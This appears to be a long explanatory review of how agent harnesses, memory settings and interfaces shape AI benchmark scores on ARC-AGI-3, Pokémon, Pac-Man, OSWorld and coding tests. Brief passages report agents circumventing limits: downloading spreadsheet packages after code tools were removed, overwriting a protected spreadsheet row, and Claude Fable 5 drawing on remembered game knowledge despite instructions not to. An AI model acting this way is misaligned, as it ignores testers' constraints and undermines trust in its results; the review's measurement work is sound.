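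A player that loses all its earlier thoughts after each move might behave this way. The replays can't separate the two explanations, and their GPT-5.5 reasoning came from a special mode designed to draw out explanations, not from the run that produced the score. Some of the evidence about Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by memory loss. In one game it finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then remembered that theory, applied it to the second level and never recovered.

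OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score of 7.8% to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell that limit leaves room for at most 42 boards, and many games take hundreds of actions.

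OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

The experiment changed retained reasoning and compaction together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also measured the context limit in tokens instead of characters, although it says this makes little difference here. OpenAI developed the model, so it had an interest in a higher score. Still, neither setting added information about the games, since retained reasoning returns the model's own earlier thoughts and compaction replaces old messages with a summary of them.

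The new settings recovered only 25.0 of the 86.7 points out of 100 that the model had been missing, or about 29% of them. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

News coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% on the semi-private games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

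### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

By September the foundation was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies, prompts it to take notes, and drops the oldest messages when space runs out. The Provider Adapter harness uses each developer's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

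| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
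| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The announcement highlights the best score with each harness: 62.7% for the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% for the Adapter at high effort. At maximum effort the Adapter scores 98.6%, so the gap there is slightly smaller than the one between the highlighted scores. At low effort the gap is more than twice as large. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies a single run for each score, so differences of a point or two within the Adapter column may well be due to chance.

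The apparent effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard column but only 0.6 in the Adapter column. The Adapter scores are too close to 100% to reveal much difference between effort levels, but the model scored 96.7% there even with reasoning switched off, so these games don't seem to require long reasoning. Much of the extra thinking under the Standard harness was probably spent on things the model had already worked out.

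In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than at low reasoning effort (17.5%). A plausible explanation is that, without private reasoning, the model did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, it would have done some of that thinking in private, and the harness would have discarded it. The scores fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

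The better memory also cut costs by 34% to 60%, depending on effort. Part of the reason may be how developers price input. They charge much less when a request begins the same way as an earlier one, because they can reuse stored work, and dropping old messages changes the beginning each time. In the artificial tasks that Lencevicius ran with GPT-6 Luna, dropping messages made a run cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much, even though it used fewer tokens.

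At maximum effort, Astra scored 37.3 points below 100 with the Standard harness, and the Adapter recovered 35.9 of those points, or 96%. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 29%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used the public games and its own harness, but it suggests that memory problems caused nearly all of Astra's shortfall and a smaller part of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This difference is plausible because, as with the text descriptions of Pong and Flappy Bird, removing an obstacle helps a model only as far as its other abilities allow.

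### Which kind of memory matters

The Standard and Adapter harnesses differ in three ways. Standard drops old messages, while the Adapter summarises them. Standard also discards the model's private reasoning, which the Adapter keeps, and invites the model to write notes, which the Adapter does not. Lencevicius separated the effects of these differences using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, where the Adapter scored 63 points higher.

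| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Share of the 63-point gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 0% |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 86% |
| Summarised (Adapter) | No | Retained | 100% |

Once the harness summarised old messages, inviting the model to take notes closed another 43% of the gap, and retaining its reasoning instead closed another 57%. Notes and retained reasoning presumably preserve some of the same plans and rules, so their effects would not add up in a harness that had both. The third row is the most interesting for the dispute because summaries and visible notes recovered most of the gap without the private reasoning, which only the model's developer can store and return.

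The percentages are imprecise because each configuration had one counted run per game, and the share for retained reasoning depends on a single run. Lencevicius also found that the Adapter's advantage was larger on deep levels than on early ones, as one would expect if forgetting did more harm over time. But he points out that this difference largely reflects where the runs stopped, so it doesn't show that the advantage grows.

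An agent can drop old messages without harm if the important facts are kept elsewhere. In June the leading entry in the foundation's competition was an agent called the Duck, which runs a small open model. According to ARC Prize (2026), the Duck continually deletes its oldest messages but turns the game state into Python variables. Lencevicius reports that it also carries a structured note about the game's world and goal from turn to turn. Its developers found that it played worse when they gave it handmade tools.

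### One harness for all, or each developer's own

The foundation argues for the Standard harness as a way to compare models under identical conditions. The harness provides everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. The foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Choosing what to write down is a skill that is useful far beyond these games, and Astra was good at it. It invented a compact shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two steps of a plan, and it scored 62.7% with these notes at maximum effort.

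Another argument for visible notes is that a tester can read them and check what the model knew at each step, whereas developers store retained reasoning in a form the tester can't read. If one developer's memory features also did some useful work that another's didn't, a comparison between the two models would partly compare those features, and the tester might never notice.

OpenAI bases its objection on how people use its models. It trains them to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and they do so in ChatGPT and Codex. A score from a test that discards this reasoning therefore comes from a configuration that customers would rarely use. The objection is even more serious for an evaluator who worries about underestimating a model, because anyone with access to the developer's service can switch these settings on.

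Identical conditions also don't guarantee a fair comparison. Every model received the same launch instructions, but those that happened to write out their reasoning kept it between steps and the others lost theirs, so the models had different amounts of memory. As in the comparisons by Shi and colleagues, holding the interface constant doesn't remove its effect on a ranking.

ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI. The people it tested had no notepad, but they didn't need one to remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. A fair human counterpart to the Standard harness would be a player who forgot every thought after each move, except for a short message to themselves. Following Firestone's advice to give people the machine's limits would mean testing some players under those conditions, and their scores might be a better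 baseline for the Standard column than the existing one.

Which score to use depends on whether note-taking is part of the ability the test is meant to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four components of that ability: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Keeping notes to preserve memory that would otherwise be lost isn't one of them. By the foundation's definition, then, note-taking looks like a task demand, and the Adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is a good measure of how well a model manages when its only lasting memory is what it writes down.

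François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted part of OpenAI's case soon after it appeared. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to any customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the foundation reported settings and costs clearly. His rule allows retained reasoning and presumably excludes the Duke harness. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score and says they measure different things.

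Lencevicius's third row suggests a compromise that neither side has proposed in these exchanges. A shared harness could summarise old messages the same way for every model and invite the model to write notes, without using any developer's private format. If his estimate holds for other models, this would keep most of the Adapter's benefit while leaving all of the model's memory open to inspection.

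### The early scores today

The most direct way to find out how much memory affected the early scores would be to run the old models through both harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, doesn't allow this comparison because it shows one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't say which harness produced it. It still lists GPT-5.6's July score of 7.78% and Opus 5's score of 30.16%, both from before the Adapter results appeared.

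The list is easy to misread as a history of progress because its scores come from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, so about 55 of those points come from a comparison on roughly equal terms. The other 37 appeared when the foundation switched to the Adapter. By November the choice of harness no longer mattered for the strongest models, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

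For the models tested at launch, the remaining evidence is indirect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores on the public games from May 2026, before GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 came out. ARC Prize's own adaptation of a general agent called OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, scored 5.2%. DreamTeam, a system in which six agents share files and build a working model of each game in code, had a reported score of 38.1%, and another entry from that month had one of 63.1%.

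These results suggest that models available in the spring could do far better on such games than official scores below 1% implied, at least with a lot of help. They also count against the idea that only a lack of memory was holding those models back, because OpenClaw had memory and still did poorly. But the foundation doesn't normally verify entries on this leaderboard, the entries' designers could study the public games in advance, and the entries differ in many ways besides memory.

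The missing scores also can't be estimated by applying OpenAI's result to the older models. Tripling Opus 4.6's 0.50% would give 1.5%, but there is no evidence that the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol holds for other models, and Opus 4.6 may already have kept more of its thinking by writing it in its replies. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose replies contained only actions, had more to gain from better memory. Their gains would have depended on how well they could use it, and their official scores of 0.20% and 0.40% give almost no information about that.

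## When the interface does part of the task

Several of the high scores on ARC Prize's community leaderboard came from agents with a lot of help. When a run passes with help, the tester may credit the model with something the interface did, which is the opposite of the error an interface failure causes. Suppose the web shop's harness offers a "fix address" command that reads the customer's email, finds the right account and fills in the form. A model that only has to type those two words will pass nearly every time, and the tester will learn almost nothing about the model from its score.

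An interface can remove an obstacle that has nothing to do with the test, as a sharper screenshot does when the Save button is too small to read. A pass is then still good evidence that the model can do the job. An interface can also give the model privileged information, such as a note in the shop's database that no page displays, and a pass then shows only that the model can use that information. Or it can make decisions for the model, as the "fix address" command does, in which case a pass mostly shows that the command works.

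Software that finds a route through a maze removes an unrelated difficulty from a test of managing a team's supplies, but in a test of navigation it makes the most important decisions for the agent.

### The Pokémon harnesses of 2025

In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player walks a character through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures and uses them in turn-based battles. Leaders of local "gyms" award badges to players who beat them. In 2025, developers livestreamed Claude, Gemini and GPT models trying to finish these games. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists what the early version of each harness supplied besides the screen image.

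| Harness | Facts about the game | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Route finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where the character can walk | Route-finding agent, running code, tools the model wrote itself | Notepad, map markers, "mental map" |
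| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, state of the team, money, colours of tiles | Buttons, a small map the model built itself | Goal tracker, notepad |

By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw (2025) argues that this doesn't show which model plays better. Both harnesses drew extra information over the screenshots, read key facts from the game's memory and had a second copy of the model criticise the first. But Gemini received more detailed labels and a text map, which was a large advantage because neither model could read the screen well. Claude arguably had the better navigation tool, which walked the character to any valid point the model chose on the visible screen.

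The Gemini harness also changed during the run. Its developer, Joel Z, a software engineer with no affiliation to Google, added a route-finding agent on 14 April, and Gemini then got through a maze it had previously failed to complete. The agent was another copy of Gemini that carried out a standard search method in its own reasoning, but the developer had recognised the problem and chosen the method. When a viewer asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, Joel Z replied, "Better framework, in my opinion."

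Later completions were also hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. Karten and colleagues point out that developers counted "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. If one harness counts each button press as a step and another counts a walk across town as one step, their totals for the same journey can differ greatly.

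In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous tester tried a fairer comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly the same scaffold. The scaffold coloured blocked tiles red and walkable tiles cyan. Without the colours, the models spent long periods trying to walk through walls, and they sometimes did so even with the colours. The scaffold also read the name of the current area from the game's memory. Without that label, a model might decide that it had jumped to a distant city. The tester was not convinced that Gemini played meaningfully better than Claude under these conditions.

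The models couldn't draw a usable map of an area even when the tester replaced the screenshot with the game's own record of which tiles were blocked. This suggests that they are weak at spatial reasoning as well as vision, although the evidence is one person's informal observation.

The tester considered help fair if it made up for poor vision or memory and left most decisions to the model. This rule is sensible but leaves some doubtful cases. For example, the models could attach permanent labels to places on the map, but the tester had to instruct them to label each door after walking through it. The labels aid memory, but knowing which places to label is arguably part of playing well.

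### One harness for several models

The PokeAgent Challenge, a 2025 research competition, tried to separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. In its speedrunning track, agents played Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while an agent thought. Karten and colleagues described each system by the information it received, its tools, its memory, how it checked its own play, and any special training. They also ran five frontier models in the same harness and compared that harness with general coding products such as Claude Code and Codex.

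| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, a network trained on scripts that a language model wrote | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, a trained network without a language model | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys, a language model with a route finder | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest, a language model with a route finder and a written guide | 2 hours 4 minutes |
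| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Without a harness, frontier models completed effectively none of the route. This shows that the harness mattered, but not which part of it, because it helped with perception, memory, planning and action all at once. The coding products had the same kinds of game information and a route finder, but lost track of how far they had got. Their problem was therefore probably in memory, planning or self-checking, for which the organisers' harness had extra tools.

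Finishing time depends on how fast a model responds as well as how well it plays. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Karten and colleagues accept that differences in their results don't reflect "raw" model ability alone.

Two of the competing teams gave their models very different kinds of help. Anthonys used direct state access to read the walkable tiles from the game's memory, and had ordinary code work out the routes. Deepest used no hidden game state, and its route finder used only the tiles the agent had already seen, much as a person would. But its guide specified where to go at each milestone and which creature to choose for an advantage over the first gym leader, and included pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. An agent can therefore get no privileged information from the game's memory and still receive many of its decisions from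 a person who knows the game.

### Playing from the screen alone

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. It gives models the raw picture, the controls and a description of each game's goal, and bans labels on the screen, facts from the game's memory and special tools. The test set has ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret. In 2025, the best models completed 0.48% of it. On three of the games, the best score was 1.6% whether or not the game paused while the model thought.

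Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal under these rules, although the same model had finished Pokémon Blue with Joel Z's harness. The two games are similar, so this is strong evidence that the harness contributed a lot to the model's success in Blue. But the budgets also differed, and Zhang and colleagues ended runs early when an agent stopped making progress, so the comparison is not matched.

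A minimal interface can also mislead a model. The instructions for Pokémon Crystal described the opening of Pokémon Red and Blue, where the player starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Crystal starts in a different town with different creatures. The instructions for PC games described a red grid over the screen that wasn't there. Those for Doom II also went beyond goals and controls, explaining how to recognise doors and when to shoot. Most of the zeros probably reflect real weaknesses, but removing tools and labels doesn't by itself make a test neutral.

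By 2026, models could do far more from screenshots alone. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed this way, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which credits the result to "a minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic didn't provide the code or the number of steps or attempts, so the announcement doesn't show how the harness handled memory.

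The replication therefore used a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or update the notes. Every 20 turns, it summarised the recent history. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached the next route when the run ended at 2,000 turns. This independently supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but the run ended before the hardest mazes, which come later in the game.

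The blogger says the game did not pause while the model thought. Yet the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes during a session of nearly seven hours, so the harness probably did pause it in effect. Pausing matters little in Pokémon, where almost nothing happens until the player acts, but it would help substantially in Doom II.

The blogger examined nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, despite claiming to let it see only the screen. One never sent the model the picture.

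Even a strict interface can't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Fable 5 had instructions not to rely on remembered facts about Pokémon. But 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, its notes already listed which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. It also recognised a trainer from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The harness had supplied none of this, so the run is good evidence that Fable 5 can operate a familiar game from pictures, but weaker evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar one.

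Other models have also made progress from screenshots. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Pokémon Blue through one general coding harness. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, taking about 4, 7 and 12 times as long as the human record. The coding products in the PokeAgent Challenge had struggled with a similar stretch of Pokémon Emerald, so some of the help a specialised harness gave in 2025 may no longer be necessary. This comparison is only suggestive because the games and harnesses differ.

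### Pac-Man with the model held fixed

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled measurement in *Where It Breaks*, using Pac-Man, a game in which the player clears a maze of pellets while avoiding ghosts. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read screenshots of the game, then kept its parameters fixed and changed only the harness.

At every decision, the harness used the game's internal state to propose up to ten routes for collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts or chasing ghosts that Pac-Man could eat. The model received a screenshot, a summary of the state and the menu of routes. It replied with one letter to choose a route, and the harness made Pac-Man's individual movements.

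The researchers varied two parts of this process. One change improved the safety checks so that they looked two moves ahead and confirmed that Pac-Man could escape after reaching a nearby pellet. The other made the harness follow the chosen route until it ended or became unsafe, instead of recalculating it after every move. Each condition had 64 games on the same map, with matched random seeds and three extra lives.

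| Safety checks | Route after the model's choice | Original model: games cleared | Trained model: games cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Recalculated each move | 17 | 40 |
| Basic | Kept | 27 | 39 |
| Better | Recalculated each move | 37 | 59 |
| Better | Kept | 37 | 62 |

For the trained model, the two changes together raised the result from 40 games (62.5%) to 62 (96.9%) without further training. The better checks alone added 19 games. Keeping the route lost one game with the basic checks but added three with the better ones. Averaging each change's effect over both orders of making the changes, as the Shapley value does, attributes 21 of the 22 extra games to the checks and one to keeping the route.

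Training mattered about as much as the harness. The trained model cleared 23 more games than the original with the simplest harness and 25 more with the best one. But the original model with the best harness cleared 37 games, almost as many as the trained model with the simplest, so comparing only those two results would hide most of the effect of training.

The gain of 22 games doesn't include all the help from the harness, because every condition used its menu of routes. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna on one map with no extra lives. Luna's prompts included the game's state, but when it had to choose each movement, it cleared none of 50 games from pictures and none from text. With a similar menu of routes, it cleared 10 from pictures and 14 from text. The state information was evidently not enough for Luna to plan its own path.

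Another comparison estimates how much access to the game's internal state helped. With the trained model and three extra lives, a harness that read this state cleared 60 of 64 games, while one that relied on screenshots and public events, such as eating a pellet, cleared 55. With no extra lives, they cleared 26 and 19. These differences could be due to chance, and the screenshot version used thousands of extra calls to the model. Still, the results suggest that most of the help came from proposing and checking routes, and less from facts hidden in the game's memory. The researchers used a single map throughout, so the balance may differ on a new one.

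### Testing for excessive help

One check is to connect a player with no skill to the same interface. In Pac-Man, this player would pick a letter from the menu at random. If it hypothetically cleared 48 of the 64 games, the trained model's choices would account for only 14 of the 62 games the model cleared. Another baseline is a player that always takes the first option, because a harness may list the best route first. The ARC Prize Foundation's harness that replays human moves would fail this check, since any player would score 100% with it.

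An agent that acts at random can score low even when the interface does the hard part of the task. A Pokémon route finder is useless to a player who picks destinations at random, but it may work perfectly for one who knows only that the next stop is the gym. To detect this, the tester can run a weaker model. If it does almost as well as a strong one, the interface may be doing most of the task, or the task may be easy for both models. The tester can find out which by running both models without the interface's help.

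The Pac-Man table includes part of such a comparison. The original model cleared 37 games in the best harness and the trained one cleared 62, so the harness did not account for the whole result. The PokeAgent results are more troubling because the harness may have made up for a weaker model. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than the average for the newer Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. However, Deepest's time comes from a single run, and the two agents had different tools.

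A tester should also try tasks that the interface's builder has never seen. Anthonys divided the first part of Pokémon Emerald into seven phases and wrote instructions for each, which would be useless in another game. Testing on VideoGameBench's secret games would expose this kind of preparation. Results can still vary between new tasks. The Duke harness scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 0.0% on another. Passing on new tasks also doesn't rule out excessive help, because a good route finder works in any maze while still making the player's decisions.

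New tasks also help detect what a model remembers from training. Fujinuma and colleagues include Tuxemon, an open-source game that resembles Pokémon but probably appears much less often in training data. If a model did much worse on Tuxemon than on Pokémon with the same interface, that would suggest memory had helped it on Pokémon, provided people found the two games about equally hard.

The last check is to list everything the interface supplies and ask whether a person gets it from the screen. For the Pokémon harnesses, part of the list might look like this:

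| What the harness supplies | Does a person get it from the screen? | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| A larger copy of the picture | Yes | Removes an obstacle |
| Colours marking walkable tiles | Usually, by recognising walls and trees | Does some of the seeing |
| A constant label with the area's name | Not constantly, so the person has to remember it | Does some of the remembering |
| A text map of places already visited | Only the part now on screen | Does some of the remembering |
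| Objects that are hidden or off screen | No | Privileged information |
| A route to a chosen place | No, the person has to work it out | Makes decisions |
| A hint to talk to a character twice | No, the person has to try it | Gives away a solution |

For example, Joel Z told Gemini that it had to speak to one character twice to get a key, which a player would normally discover by accident or from a guide. He defended the hint as compensation for a bug in the game. The hint is reasonable if the aim is to see how far Gemini can get, but a person playing the same version would have faced the bug without it.

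The list should cover what a person sees over time, not just in one picture. A single Pac-Man screenshot doesn't show which way a ghost is moving. In one diagnosis, Wang and colleagues found that the safety check rejected every tested move in 292 of 431 situations when it had to rely on estimates from screenshots. Supplying the ghosts' true directions reduced this to 92. Those directions came from the game's internal state, but a person could have seen them by watching the game.

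### People and models through the same interface

People can easily see what is on a screen, so an overlay that marks walls may only give a model information that people already get by looking. Forbidding the overlay for fairness would put the model at a disadvantage. But many agents can also run code, search for routes and keep exact notes. In the PokeAgent Challenge, agents that had route finders but couldn't see the screen as easily as people competed against times that people had presumably achieved with an ordinary controller and their own sense of direction.

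Testing people through the model's interface removes some of this difference, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on a small scale. The human player saw only the latest picture, chose an action and waited at least half a second for the next one, while the game continued in real time. The researchers reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land and Doom II this way. A co-author also finished three simple practice games: clicking on circles, dragging them along paths and moving through mazes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit every circle in the clicking game, but completed only 10% of the dragging game and 80% of the mazes.

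Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed the practice games because of their own weaknesses. The human results show that the interface supplied enough information and allowed the necessary actions, but it may still have suited people better than models, since people could rely on their own sight and memory. The players had also designed the test and knew what to do. People from outside the project would have been a better check, like the five newcomers who played the V-MAGE games with the same pauses as the models.

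Giving people the model's help would be just as useful. A tester could ask one group to play Pokémon normally and another to play with the coloured tiles, the text map and the route finder, then compare their times. If the colours help a model greatly but make no difference to people, they probably replace something that people do easily, such as recognising a wall. If the route finder gets both models and people through a cave much faster, it does something that people also find hard, and a model's success with it is poor evidence that the model can navigate. Times or numbers of moves are better for this comparison than pass rates, because most people would finish the cave with or without the help.

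## What a score through one interface says about another

Testers usually want to apply a score to work outside the test, where the agent may have a different interface. They first need to know which interface the score describes, and a test's name can mislead them. In OSWorld, a test on desktop programs, an agent uses a Linux computer to edit spreadsheets, change settings or retouch images, so it sounds like a test of using a screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all 361 tasks and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one of these, the agent must force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30% of the tasks, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, it can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with a script, and the verifier accepts the result because it checks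 only the final state.

An agent that scores 70% on OSWorld may have passed all of the tasks that suit typed commands and fewer than half of the others, or all of the others and only a third of those that suit typed commands. A company whose booking system has no command line would be much better served by the second kind of agent. On OSWorld's official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than agents limited to the screen. Removing those tools doesn't ensure that the score measures only how well an agent uses the screen, because Epoch AI saw some agents without them download spreadsheet packages anyway.

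### The new OSWorld

The *OSWorld* website lists OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, as the latest version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The designers made operating a GUI the main thing the tasks test.

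At launch, the best agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, roughly the average share of a task's checkpoints it met, was 54.8%. Epoch AI charts only full completions. Scores have risen since. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.4% for full completion and 68.3% for partial credit, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% and 66.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are presumably partial scores. These scores can't be ranked reliably because Meta used its own harness and an August version of the tasks, and some other entries cover only the tasks that run offline.

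The new version did not close the gap that Epoch AI found. In the launch tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the screen. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by extracting information from a web page's internal state. Some harnesses make this easier. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives its agent shell commands on the same machine as the mouse and keyboard.

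Bypassing the screen didn't always work. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the code of a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Still, an OSWorld 2.0 score reflects a mix of screen work and programming, and the mix varies from model to model. The researchers also labelled runs by whether the agent handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it, perhaps because it took a shortcut. These labels are more useful than the total score to someone who wants to know whether an agent can close a moving pop-up.

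### Understanding or habit

A score can also depend on the names of the actions. Developers often train agents by fine-tuning a model on records of a stronger model's successful runs. If those runs used the test's own interface, the model's score on that test would rise whether it learned what each action does or only learned to output the word "click" on a certain kind of page.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation (PIPE) to tell the two apart. PIPE renames the actions but leaves the tasks and the software's behaviour unchanged. One version uses synonyms, so that "click" becomes "press", and the other uses meaningless symbols. Both versions still describe what each action does.

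The researchers applied PIPE to 16 environments from two collections of agent tests. The largest drop was in WebShop, where the fine-tuned model AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. In a similar case, a trained agent kept writing "click" after the shop had rejected it and listed the valid actions. The interface showed and allowed everything the task required, so the agent had failed to adapt.

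A fairer comparison uses the same model before and after training. The table gives some of these scores, with the two renamed versions averaged.

| Model and environment | Before training, original names | Before training, new names | After training, original names | After training, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
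| Gemma3-12B, ALFWorld | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 |

In WebShop, training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 75.7 points with the original names and 68.6 with the new ones, so about 91% of the gain carried over. In ScienceWorld, only about 39% carried over. In ALFWorld, training raised the scores of both models in the table with the original names but lowered them with the new names.

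Renaming can also hurt a model without this training. In the version of WebShop used to test AgentLM-14b, GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but 1.3 with symbols. Symbols may therefore be hard to use even without a habit to overcome, so AgentLM-14b's collapse with synonyms is better evidence of habit than a low score with symbols would be.

Gu and colleagues also gave models both names for every action and counted which they used. If a model uses the original name *n*ₖ times in task *k* and the synonym *m*ₖ times, its interface reliance over *K* tasks is

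IR = exp[(1/*K*) Σₖ ln((*n*ₖ + 1) / (*m*ₖ + 1))]

A value of 1 means no preference for the old names. In ALFWorld, the larger AgentLM-70b had a value of 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In WebShop, AgentLM-70b had a value of 0.93, but its score still fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names and to 0 when symbols did. A model can show no preference for the old names and still fail without them, so a tester has to remove the names to find out whether the model depends on them.

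### Coding and everyday tasks

In games, the choice of harness can greatly change a score. Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points at every effort level. Most recent tests on software engineering show much smaller effects.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old messages. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

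Cost varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it cost only 8% more. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes similar results from HarnessTax, a University of California, Berkeley study in which pass rates changed by a few points while costs multiplied. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks. For each of two models, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of that ratio.

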